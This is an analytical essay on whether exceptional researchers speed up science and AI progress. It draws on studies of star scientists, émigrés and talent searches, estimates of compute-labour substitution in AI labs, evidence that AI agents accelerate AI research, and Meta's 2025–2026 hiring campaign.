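Deaths are a cleaner test than dismissals by a dictatorship, which may disrupt research in other ways too. In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) studied 112 eminent academics who died early and unexpectedly. Their collaborators' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8 percent and did not recover. The losses were concentrated among collaborators who worked on similar ideas, while physical proximity and friendship mattered less. That may be why Waldinger found no loss among professors who had only shared a department with a dismissed scientist.

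A leading scientist's death can harm collaborators but create opportunities for outsiders. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examines everyone in the dead scientist's area. It covers 452 leading life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at a median age of 61. An algorithm that compares the content of papers identified 3,076 small subfields in which these scientists had worked, which were then compared with 31,142 similar subfields whose stars were still alive.

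After a star scientist died, former collaborators published 20.7 percent fewer papers in the subfield, while other researchers published 8.6 percent more. Collaborators had written only about 11 percent of the papers, so the total rose by about 5 percent, though that estimate is imprecise. The new work was unusually good, judging by citations. Non-collaborators published 38 percent more papers that ranked among the most-cited 1 percent in biomedicine, while their number of little-cited papers hardly changed. Most of the growth came from people who had published little or nothing in the subfield before. They worked on its central topics but drew on ideas from elsewhere and seldom cited the star's work.

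Few of the stars had the means to block rivals. In their last five years, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that judge grant applications to the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, and another three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders preferred not to challenge such a prominent figure. In support of this, outside work grew by about 18 percent after the death of a star with above-median funding and by only about 1 percent after the death of one with less. A star's surviving friends could still keep outsiders out. Outsiders entered less where the star's collaborators controlled grants or journals, and there were signs of the same pattern where researchers formed a close-knit group. These comparisons between kinds of subfield are only correlations, since stars and fields differ in many other ways.

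The gain for science as a whole is also uncertain, because the newcomers would presumably have done something useful in the fields they came from. More importantly, the death of a 61-year-old shows what happens when an established scientist stops working, but not what the field would have looked like if that person had never entered it. A brilliant scientist might speed up a field for twenty years and then hold it back for ten. Borjas and Doran quote a passage from the 112-death study in which its team admitted they could think of "no experiment, natural or otherwise," that would capture the benefits a star had brought while alive.

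### Does measured ability predict output?

All these events involved people who had already succeeded, so they provide little evidence about whether raw ability produced the success. Early test scores provide more. Among the International Mathematical Olympiad participants whom Agarwal and Gaule followed, each extra point, out of a possible 42, was associated with about 2.6 percent more mathematics papers and 4.5 percent more citations in later life. A ten-point difference corresponds to roughly 30 percent more papers and 55 percent more citations. These participants were already among the best young mathematicians in their countries, so ability, or at least whatever the contest measures, still makes a difference even among the very able.

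At 2.6 and 4.5 percent a point, the gap Agarwal and Gaule found between equal scorers from poor and rich countries was as large as the gap associated with 16 to 19 points in the contest, or around two fifths of the whole scale. This doesn't prove that universities or money caused the difference. The study counts only mathematics, so a medallist who became a superb engineer looks like a loss. *Finding Young Einsteins*, a newer paper by Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang, extends the approach to the science olympiads, which produce about 1,000 medallists a year, and calls teenage competitions a powerful signal of talent.

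The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, an American project that began in the 1970s, recruited children who scored in the top 1 percent on the mathematics part of the SAT, a university entrance exam, by the age of 13. *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* reports that, among 1,586 of them, those with higher childhood scores were more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication more than 25 years later. This held separately among people whose highest degree was a bachelor's, a master's or a doctorate, so access to better qualifications can't be the whole reason high scorers did more.

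This result is consistent with the weak correlations expected within such a select group, because small correlations can make a large difference to rare outcomes. Suppose the correlation between ability and success within the top 1 percent is only 0.18, and one person in 20 achieves something notable. Notable achievers would be more than twice as common in the most able quarter of the group as in the least able quarter.

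High ability was nevertheless far from enough. *Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females*, by Lubinski, Benbow and Kell, followed two groups from the same project for four decades. In these groups, 4.1 percent had tenure at a major research university, 2.3 percent had become senior executives at large or well-known companies, and 2.4 percent were lawyers at major firms. Together the participants held 681 patents and had published 7,572 refereed articles. Even people with extreme scores mostly did something other than research. *When lightning strikes twice*, by Makel and colleagues (2016), traced 259 people from a separate talent search whose childhood results corresponded to an IQ of at least 160. By age 40, 37 percent had doctorates and 9 percent held patents, but only 4.3 percent had tenure at a research-intensive university.

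These rates are far above those of the general population. But at these rates, a country that found a thousand more such children might gain only a few dozen tenured researchers at its leading universities, unless it also changed what attracts able people to research. None of these studies is an experiment, and children who score well at 13 often have educated parents and good schools, which could also help their careers.

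### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement disappears once we separate existing researchers from new ones. The average researcher already in the field did not gain from brilliant arrivals in either American case. Chemical inventors did about as well as before, and mathematicians in Soviet-style fields did worse. The two cases differed in whether the newcomers drew other people into the field. American companies could hire more chemists as they found uses for them, especially during and after the Second World War. Mathematics departments had almost no new posts, so an excellent émigré usually took a job that an American would have had.

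New ideas alone don't seem to be enough to raise a field's output. Soviet mathematicians brought many, and the share of American citations that went to Soviet work roughly tripled after 1990, but total output did not clearly increase. But losing access to ideas does do harm. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, by Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, examines the First World War and the boycott of German and other Central European scientists that followed it. Scientists who had relied on the latest research from abroad became less productive than those who had relied on research from home, and the output of basic science declined. A field needs both new ideas and people with the time and pay to develop them.

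The star deaths are harder to compare with the arrivals because they changed who was willing to enter a subfield without changing how many scientists there were. An eminent person can draw people into a field, as the émigré chemists did, or discourage them from entering, as some of the life scientists apparently did. Age may explain part of the difference. The average émigré chemist was 45 in 1933 and brought something new to America, whereas the typical life scientist had spent decades developing the ideas that outsiders would have had to challenge.

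### How AI compares

AI companies resemble the chemical industry of the 1940s more than the mathematics departments of the 1990s, at least in hiring. The leading laboratories have created many new posts and compete for people to fill them. xquant's *Where have the International Math Olympiad Gold Medallists Ended up* places OpenAI among the medallists' top four employers, although it was by far the youngest company competing for them. Newcomers to a growing laboratory are less likely to displace other researchers, but they may take computing time from others' experiments, because everyone there shares a limited amount of compute. University computer science departments have limited compute too, and they also have a fixed number of posts, as the mathematics departments did.

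Recruits to AI differ in how new their ideas are. A mathematician or physicist who moves into AI can bring methods that few people there know, much as Soviet experts did. A recruit from a rival laboratory more often brings techniques that the rival has kept secret. These help the new employer catch up but do less to move the most advanced laboratories forward, because the rival already has them.

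Eminent people can influence what others in AI work on, as the dispute over *Perceptrons* suggests. It is less clear whether they can still discourage outsiders, because a researcher with an unpopular idea now has many possible employers and investors. But testing an idea at full scale costs so much that a few managers decide which ideas get a trial, which gives them more direct control than most of the 452 life scientists had. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to sciences in which expensive equipment concentrates the work in a handful of large teams, and the most advanced AI research fits that description well.

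A famous recruit could have a larger or smaller effect on safety research than on the rest of the field. Safety research began with few people, so a recruit who attracts students and colleagues could enlarge it a great deal, as the émigrés did with their branches of chemistry. But its early researchers also formed a close-knit community with strong shared views, and in the life sciences outsiders seemed slowest to join groups like that.

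## Is AI progress limited by researchers or by computing power?

An AI laboratory may have too few chips for its researchers, much as mathematics departments in the 1990s had too few posts for the people who arrived. If every idea needs a large experiment and the chips are all in use, hiring another brilliant researcher mostly lengthens the queue for chips. But hiring still speeds the laboratory up if a good researcher can learn the same thing from a small experiment. Economists have tried to work out which is closer to the truth by using company data to estimate a production function for AI research, an equation that relates the inputs of research to its output.

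### How researchers and compute combine

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, start from this equation:

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, and dA/dt is how fast it is rising. F is research effort, which a laboratory produces from its research compute, K, and its researchers' labour, L. The constant θ (theta) sets how productive research is overall.

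The exponent φ (phi) measures whether ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A turns the left-hand side into a percentage growth rate and the right-hand side into θ × A^(φ−1) × F^λ. If φ is below 1, A^(φ−1) shrinks as A grows, so a laboratory with constant effort improves by a smaller percentage each year. For example, if φ is 0 and λ is 1, a laboratory that has doubled its efficiency needs twice the effort to keep improving by the same percentage each year.

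The exponent λ (lambda) sets the penalty for working in parallel. There is no penalty when λ is 1, but when it is lower, some of the extra effort goes to waste, for instance because two teams try the same idea. If λ is 0.5, doubling effort speeds up progress by only 41 percent.

Most of the dispute is about F, which has this form:

F = [γ × K^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The weight γ (gamma) sets how much compute counts relative to labour, and the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one can replace the other. If σ is above 1, they are substitutes, and a laboratory can make up for a shortage of chips with more people. If σ is below 1, they are complements, like taxis and drivers. A firm with ten taxis gains little from a hundredth driver. If σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ).

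Suppose a laboratory doubles its researchers and holds the other input fixed, with equal weights on the two. The gain in research effort depends on σ as follows:

| Elasticity of substitution | Gain from doubling researchers | Gain from unlimited researchers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.58 | 47% | No limit |
| 1 | 41% | No limit |
| 0.5 | 33% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 8% | 8% |
| 0 | None | None |

If the number of researchers doubles, it makes little difference whether the elasticity is 2.58 or 1. The value of recruitment depends on whether the elasticity is close to zero, because at 0.1 the first doubling already produces almost all the gain that extra people could ever add. The parallel penalty then reduces any gain. With λ at 0.5, a 41 percent gain in effort speeds up progress by 19 percent.

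### Four laboratories and two answers

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how laboratories responded to prices. If people and compute are easy to swap, a laboratory should shift heavily towards whichever becomes cheaper. Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each for one company in one year.

They first used raw research compute as K and estimated an elasticity of 2.58, meaning that when wages rose by 1 percent relative to the price of compute, compute per employee rose by about 2.6 percent. They then replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a laboratory could run at close to the scale of its largest models, and the elasticity was −0.10. The economic model doesn't allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

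The same history supports both answers. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and laboratories bought far more of it per employee, which suggests that they were substituting compute for researchers. But the largest models grew faster than compute got cheaper, so full-scale experiments became more expensive. For example, if the price of compute halves while the largest models need ten times as much of it, a full-scale experiment costs five times as much. Laboratories still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, which suggests that researchers could not replace them.

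The 2.58 estimate is questionable. If raw compute were the right input, adding the size of training runs to the regression should have barely changed the estimate, but it fell to roughly zero. The estimate also drops to 1.49 using only data from 2020 on, and to 0.89 using a different method of calculating compute prices.

The near-zero estimate is based on worse data. Whitfill and Wu relied on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and they applied this ratio to every company and year. This makes the number of full-scale experiments per laboratory constant by assumption. An error in the ratio would not affect the estimate if the true ratio had stayed the same, but the estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed much over the decade. According to another estimate for 2024, OpenAI spent 90 percent of its research and development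 compute on experiments and 10 percent on final training runs.

The second estimate also has a wide margin of error. With the larger of the two standard errors that Whitfill and Wu report, its 95 percent confidence interval runs up to about 0.7. At 0.7, doubling the number of researchers would raise effort by 38 percent, so the estimate is consistent with hiring being either useless or nearly as useful as in the first specification.

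A more basic problem for the question of gifted newcomers is that Whitfill and Wu treat all labour as alike. Their headcounts don't separate researchers from other staff, so hiring Alec Radford counts the same as hiring an accountant. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that models of this kind imply that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford, which is implausible.

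A few researchers could also get around a shortage of chips, a possibility that is missed when all researchers are treated as alike. Whitfill and Wu allow for researchers learning about large models from small ones. If results at a thousandth of the full scale carry over, the compute for one full-scale run is enough for 1,000 useful experiments. They treat this multiplier as fixed, but judging which small results will hold up at scale is a skill, and someone unusually good at it gets more useful experiments out of the same chips. If the elasticity is zero and experiments are the scarce input, that person could raise a laboratory's research effort when a hundred ordinary recruits could not.

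### Two ideas and a great deal of compute

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) examines the ideas themselves rather than prices. An earlier study had estimated that better methods cut the computation needed to train a language model of a given quality by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. To find out which methods were responsible, Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without each improvement and compared how much computation they needed.

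Few of the improvements even halved the computation needed, and their gains overlapped. The separate gains multiply to a 21.7-fold saving over the older recurrent networks, but a model with all the tested improvements achieved only a 7.9-fold saving.

The missing gains appeared when the researchers varied the size of the models. Recurrent networks fell further behind transformers as compute increased. They needed about 8 times as much compute as transformers to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extrapolating this trend to the computing budgets of 2023 makes the switch to transformers worth a factor of 352. Correcting the physicists' rule for dividing compute between model size and data was worth another factor of 3.7, and this effect also grew with scale. Everything else the researchers counted came to a factor of 2.6.

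These multiply to a total gain of about 3,360. Because the gains multiply, Gundlach and colleagues compared their logarithms. By that measure, the two scale-dependent changes, which together give a gain of about 1,300, account for 88 percent of the total, and the transformer alone accounts for 72 percent.

This is good evidence that a handful of ideas can matter far more than years of tinkering, which favours the view that exceptional people have large effects. But the value of those ideas also depends on computing power. For a model trained with 10^16 calculations, a tiny amount by current standards, all the algorithmic progress since 2012 might amount to only a 20-fold gain. The transformer, which eight people developed, kept growing in value for years because other people paid for bigger computers.

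Algorithmic efficiency can therefore appear to grow without any new ideas. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of laboratories training one particular kind of transformer, unchanged, with more compute each year. Its efficiency advantage over the old recurrent networks grows by about 63 percent a year, while its advantage over an ordinary transformer doesn't grow at all. Anyone who credits researchers with the whole yearly gain will overestimate what hiring achieves.

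An idea that works well only at large scale is hard to recognise at small scale. A newcomer without much compute may have an idea as important as the transformer and be unable to show that it works, and a laboratory may reject it after a small test.

The factor of 352 is a long extrapolation, since the largest model tested had 29 million parameters, about 6,000 times fewer than GPT-3. The two changes still made up most of the total when Gundlach and colleagues raised or lowered the key exponent gap by 25 percent. They did not test better training data, and their reconstruction falls short of the earlier estimate by a factor of 6.5. The study also stops in 2023, before the biggest gains from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training reinforces the behaviour that scored well.

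### What would extra researchers buy?

We can draw some conclusions about hiring without knowing σ. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use the "return to research", which is the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1 percent and stays higher. In the symbols above, it is λ/(1 − φ). If growth is steady, it equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort.

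They estimate that efficiency and research effort each roughly triple every year. The efficiency figure comes from an earlier study of language models. The effort figure is based on estimates that staff at the leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025 and that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. Since efficiency and effort grow at about the same rate, the return to research is about 1.

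These figures can be used to express the effect of hiring as time saved. If effort triples every year anyway, permanently doubling it puts the field about seven and a half months ahead (ln 2/ln 3 of a year). Doubling only the researchers, with equal weights, brings forward progress in methods by nearly four months at an elasticity of 1 and by less than one month at an elasticity of 0.1. Adding 5 percent more researchers of average quality would save about eight days at an elasticity of 1.

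Even those eight days depend on the field remaining 5 percent larger than it otherwise would be as it grows. If the workforce tripled in a year, a single group of newcomers would shrink to under 2 percent of it. So if a few hundred gifted people had a large effect on the pace, they must have been very different from the average researcher, attracted others, or persuaded somebody to pay for more compute.

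Researchers as a whole still matter a great deal, because much of the hiring only offsets the growing difficulty of finding ideas. If compute kept tripling each year but the number of researchers stopped growing, yearly gains in efficiency would eventually fall from threefold to about 1.7-fold, assuming equal weights, an elasticity of 1 and a return to research of 1. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If laboratories spend sensibly, that share is also the weight on labour, and doubling the researchers would raise effort by about 26 percent, compared with 41 percent under equal weights.

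Cunningham and colleagues were mainly interested in AI systems that do AI research. They asked when such systems could keep speeding up progress without any growth in staff or compute, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. They measured capability with a benchmark, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and found that the threshold is a 15 percent rise in research productivity for each extra point. A 15 percent rise in effort eventually makes methods about 15 percent more efficient. Since the index rises by about 6.5 points for every unit of the natural logarithm of efficiency, that adds roughly one more point, which raises productivity again.

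Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that each one-point rise in the index actually makes engineers 9 percent more productive. Engineers at Anthropic reported that AI made them four times as productive after the index had risen by 16 points, and the sixteenth root of four is about 1.09. At that rate, each point leads to only a little over half a point more, so the process fades out. Cunningham's team thinks the fourfold figure is too high, but also that the effect of each point is growing.

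The conclusion depends heavily on how fast methods are improving. One estimate they list is tenfold a year, counting every stage of training. At that rate, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would be about 7 percent, below the current 9 percent. Tadepalli's result was similarly uncertain. In a model where AI gradually takes over research tasks, progress became self-sustaining in 49 percent of the simulations, and the speed of efficiency gains was the largest source of uncertainty. That model leaves out the compute needed for experiments, so it can't be used to determine whether a lack of chips would slow AI researchers down.

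### AI labour as a test

No laboratory has published an experiment that randomly gave some teams more researchers and others more compute, though Cunningham and colleagues propose one. Since 2025, however, laboratories have added a large amount of cognitive labour by using AI agents. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If extra labour were useless without more experiments, these agents should have contributed little to AI progress.

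The most detailed evidence is about Anthropic, which invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to review its internal data and interview staff (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) puts the central estimate at 1.9 times the rate between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, measured on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index.

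According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current speed-up to AI assistance and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). METR's estimate of the speed-up also ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models.

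If AI labour did double the pace, it must have multiplied researchers' output by much more than two. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) attributes growth in capabilities to better methods and more training compute. If each contributed half of the old growth and only methods speed up, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra uses a range of two to three times. If labour and experiments are equally important and the elasticity is 1, the labour needed is the square of that speedup, or four to nine times as much. Ideas also run out faster when progress is faster, so Cotra guesses that about ten times as much will be needed by late 2026. Anthropic's staff informally report an increase of about twelvefold.

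The same arithmetic helps narrow down the elasticity, σ. If compute is fixed and the two inputs have equal weights, a laboratory needs about six times the labour to triple its research effort at an elasticity of 2.58, and nine times at 1. At 0.5 or below, no amount of labour would be enough. METR's finding, if right, is therefore hard to reconcile with an elasticity near zero. It doesn't rule one out, because Anthropic's compute for experiments may also have grown faster, and AI agents may have reduced the compute that experiments need by writing more efficient code or learning more from small tests.

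AI labour may also have had little to do with the change. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that growth in the best score on its index sped up by 90 percent in April 2024, around when laboratories turned to reinforcement learning and models that reason at length before answering. The blogger nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) that only OpenAI sped up then, and that Anthropic's scores show one similar jump, in late 2025. The two companies may have gained from the same technique at different times. Nobody credited AI agents with the first jump, because they were not yet good enough. METR itself thought other factors were probably important in late 2025, so the disagreement is mainly about what has kept the pace high since then, and the redactions matter most for that question.

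OpenAI's own data show a sharper break. In November 2026 the company published the pretraining loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. This means that the model's uncertainty at each step, expressed as a number of equally likely options, fell by about 2 percent a year before the break and 14 percent a year after it.

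This is weaker evidence about labour than it looks. In *gw's Shortform*, a commenter called gw (2026) offers the more ordinary explanation that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of human research and a backlog of compute all at once. Brockman had given a similar description of the model released around the time of the break. If gw is right, people found the ideas at a normal pace and OpenAI was slow to use them.

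Loss can improve faster without capabilities improving faster. GPT-4o and a later OpenAI model, o3, had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on the Epoch index, largely because of reinforcement learning, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Jared Kaplan, the physicist who led the scaling-law research and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. Two capability indices don't show the break that appears in OpenAI's loss. METR researchers suggested in December that this may be because models differ in how well they use longer outputs, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

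### From AI agents to human recruits

The low return on extra labour is the part of Cotra's analysis that applies best to people. On Cotra's assumptions, doubling the pace of progress takes between four and ten times the labour, because experiments need chips and ideas get harder to find. Both reasons apply to human labour as much as to AI.

Human recruits would probably do worse than this, because AI agents add speed as well as numbers. Cotra compares a tenfold gain to giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes in the outside world. Ten times as many people would have to divide up the work and explain it to one another, and some steps can't start until others finish, however many people there are. Cotra doubts that any amount of hiring could have given Anthropic the same speed-up. The production function represents this kind of crowding with a λ below 1.

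In a laboratory that is short of chips, human researchers have one advantage over AI agents, because they need compute only to test their ideas. Running an agent uses compute that could have gone to an experiment. A researcher with good judgement may also need less compute for testing than a colleague does.

Agents are also better at some parts of research than others. If they take over most of the coding and leave people to choose what to test, choosing becomes the bottleneck, and the few people who choose exceptionally well become more valuable. Their advantage may not last. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of research decisions made by its models and by human researchers. The 2025 models did better than the humans half the time, and by April 2026 a newer model did so 64 percent of the time.

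How much a newcomer adds from now on depends on whether AI multiplies people's work or adds to it. If AI makes every researcher ten times as productive, 10 percent more researchers still means 10 percent more labour. That raises research effort by about 5 percent if labour and computing power have equal weights and an elasticity of substitution of 1. But if AI agents work independently and already do nine tenths of the research, 10 percent more people adds only 1 percent to labour and, on the same assumptions, about half a percent to effort. Whitfill and Wu assume the second case once AI can fully replace a researcher. Anthropic's staff seem to be describing the first when they talk about how much faster they work.

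## How much better are the best AI researchers, and what did hiring them achieve?

Average recruits bring AI forward only by days, so the effect of talented newcomers depends largely on how far the best researchers exceed the average, above all in research taste. Forecasters have tried to estimate this gap. Since 2025, companies have also run something like an experiment by paying enormous sums for researchers they believed had exceptional taste.

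### What is good taste worth?

In the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calculates a company's research effort by multiplying its researchers' average taste by the rate at which it can run experiments. Taste here includes both choosing experiments and learning from them. Doubling the average taste would therefore double the company's research effort without more chips. The forecasters estimate that the best researcher in a thousand has 3.7 times the median researcher's taste, meaning that each experiment this person selects is worth 3.7 times as much.

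The forecasters also assume a lognormal distribution, in which each standard deviation multiplies taste by the same factor. The best in a thousand is about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, so the factor is 3.7^(1/3.1), or about 1.53. About one researcher in six would then be at least one and a half times as good as the median, and one in 44 at least 2.3 times as good. The evidence for these numbers is thin. They relied on a survey with 12 responses, and they say that only some of the model's parameters are based on data and the rest are "intuitive guesses".

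Their use of an average matters more than the exact figure. In a laboratory of 1,000 people, replacing a median researcher with the best in a thousand raises average taste by 0.25 percent. If research effort triples every year, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, that puts the laboratory less than a day ahead. But if the newcomer chooses everyone's experiments, and the previous choices were average, effort rises 3.4-fold and the laboratory gains about 13 months. Real laboratories presumably already have someone better than average in charge, and if that person was the best in 44, the gain is about five months.

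So the same recruit could be worth a day or several months, depending on how much of the laboratory's compute they control. One reader objected to the model, suspecting that the top 0.3 percent of researchers add more than their share because they set research directions. The forecasters agreed that a more realistic version would have to track each person's experiment budget, but thought this would be complicated.

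Nobody has tested whether each further standard deviation multiplies taste by the same amount. The forecasters made a rough check with their 12 responses, comparing the gain per standard deviation between the 90th percentile and the top researcher with the gain between the median and the top. If the factor were constant, the ratio of the two would be 1. It was 1.01 if the top researcher is the best of 1,000, and 0.95 if the best of 100. Both ratios are close to 1, but they show only that 12 people's guesses are consistent with one another.

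The formula becomes less reliable further from the median. It implies that a one-in-a-million researcher is about 7.4 times as good as the median. At nine standard deviations, which no human reaches, it implies ideas about 50 times as good, and the same reader had no idea whether that was right. The forecasters replied that their model limits taste, so at that level taste grows more slowly than the formula implies.

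Taste may also change with experience. Researchers develop it partly by running experiments and seeing what happens, and it goes out of date as the field moves on. A brilliant mathematician may therefore have little of it on arriving at an AI laboratory, and a veteran may owe much of theirs to experiments run on chips that a previous employer paid for.

An average may be the wrong measure. Wei argues in *AI research is a max-performance domain* that researchers should be judged by their best five works, so tens of failed projects a year don't matter if they produce a seminal work every few years. On this view, a modest edge can have large effects. Suppose the quality of each researcher's ideas follows a bell curve, and only ideas three standard deviations above an ordinary researcher's average change the field. About one in 740 of the ordinary researcher's ideas would do so. For a colleague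 whose ideas are one standard deviation better on average, it would be one in 44, about 17 times as often. But when success is this rare, luck plays a large part in who achieves it, so it is hard to tell from researchers' records whether they were gifted or lucky.

### Can experts recognise a good idea in advance?

A laboratory that wants to hire for taste has to recognise it. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested how much experienced researchers agree about proposals for AI safety research. They had the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals in response to 45 prompts. One prompt asked what research would help when defences score well on tests but fail against new attacks. Ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them scored the proposals for each prompt, first alone and then in pairs, revising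 their scores after discussing their disagreements. Baig and colleagues then compared each researcher's scores with those of the two researchers in the other pair, so that agreement reached through discussion within a pair didn't count.

Before discussion, two researchers preferred the same proposal 53 percent of the time, when chance would have given 50. If the scores follow a bell curve, that means a correlation of only about 0.09 between two researchers' judgements. After discussion, agreement reached 68 percent where the researcher reported strong confidence, a correlation of about 0.54, but researchers reported strong confidence in fewer than a fifth of the comparisons. For every other combination of confidence and stage, agreement was between 42 and 59 percent. Even on a final set of 92 pairs, from which the team had removed the close calls, agreement was 77 percent.

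Some disagreements had mundane causes, such as one person misreading a proposal, while others were about whether a technique would work. The test may also understate how well experts can judge, because a single AI model wrote all the proposals and they may have varied less in quality than real ones do. Nobody carried the proposals out, so we can't tell whether the researchers who disagreed with the majority were wrong or had better taste. AI models did no better at predicting the researchers' preferences. The best model tested, Claude Fable 5, scored 60 percent, and nearly all the others were close to chance.

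If experienced people agree this little beforehand, companies can't easily identify gifted newcomers by their ideas and will tend to pay for past success instead.

### A firm's rank and the field's pace

Companies judge a hire by whether it helps them beat their rivals, but whether the hire sped up AI depends on how capable the world's best model is at a given date. Suppose three laboratories would score 100, 95 and 80 on some index, and the third hires enough good people to reach 96 instead. It moves up to second, but the best model still scores 100. If the recruits came from the leader, and the leader reached only 98 without them, the third laboratory would still rise to second, but the field would have slowed down.

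Moving researchers between laboratories can still help the field, because they may do better work with a new employer's chips or spread methods that the leading laboratory lacks. Recruits from outside AI directly increase the number of people working on it, but their taste in AI research is the hardest to judge.

### Meta after Llama 4

Meta's hiring campaign is the closest thing to an experiment. In April 2025 the company released Llama 4, which reviewers widely panned. Meta later admitted that it had boosted the published test scores by using special unreleased versions. In June, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of the data company Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new research unit (Kahn, 2026, *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*). Wang and Mark Zuckerberg then offered researchers at rival laboratories pay packages,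 including shares, that reportedly reached hundreds of millions of dollars.

The unit's first model, Muse Spark, appeared in April 2026. By Meta's own figures, it was competitive but rarely first. It scored 89.5 percent on a test of doctoral-level science questions, while the leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic scored between 92.7 and 94.3 percent. It beat them all on a difficult health test. An update in July still trailed the leaders on one measure of coding (Weiss, 2026, *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark*).

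Meta had climbed further by September, when the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Muse Spark 1.3 third on its benchmark index, behind two Anthropic models (24/7 Wall St., *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall*, 2026), though only Meta's partners could use it. In October a larger effort, Muse Wonder Full, came within two points of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on the same index (Riley, *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models*, 2026). It beat Opus 5.5 on two tests of long coding projects but lost, 59 percent to 70.5 percent, on a test of rebuilding a whole program from scratch.

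Meta looked weaker after Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its index at the end of October. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places, led by Anthropic's Opus 5.5 at 58. Muse Wonder, the sister model of Muse Wonder Full, scored 44, two points below a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Meta did better among cheaper models. Its small model, Muse Ember, matched Anthropic's small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, at about a third of the cost per task (Artificial Analysis, *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36*, 2026).

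Within about a year of the hiring campaign, Meta went from an embarrassing failure to a place near the front, without taking a lasting lead. It's hard to say how much of this was due to the new hires, because Meta also committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing infrastructure over the same period. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) says the company trained the Wonder models at a gigawatt-scale data centre. It attributes their better performance on unfamiliar tasks to larger and stronger base models, which take a lot of compute to train.

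Muse Spark is better evidence of what the recruits contributed, because Meta deliberately kept it small. Meta says its rebuilt methods matched the capabilities of one of the Llama 4 models with less than a tenth of the compute. If methods across the field make training three times as efficient each year, a tenfold gain would normally take about two years, but Meta achieved it in one. The simplest explanation is that Llama 4 was about a year behind the best methods when it came out, and the recruits knew what their former employers were doing. Muse Spark was also Meta's first model to reason step by step before answering, which rivals' models already did. Much of what Meta gained from the hiring was therefore faster access to techniques that others had already found.

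None of this did much to improve the most capable model available. Although Meta had been recruiting from its rivals, that model still came mostly from Anthropic and OpenAI. Meta also shared less than before. Anyone could download and modify its Llama models, but it kept Muse Spark mostly for its own products. The campaign may have frightened rivals into moving faster, but Meta's own research probably did little to speed up AI.

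### Google DeepMind's losses

Google DeepMind, by contrast, is a leading laboratory that lost some of its best-known people. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports an analysis by the data company Zeki of 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. DeepMind hired about 12 such people for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two for each one who left by the third quarter of 2026. In 2025, the ratio was 3 at Meta, 5.7 at OpenAI and 22 at Anthropic.

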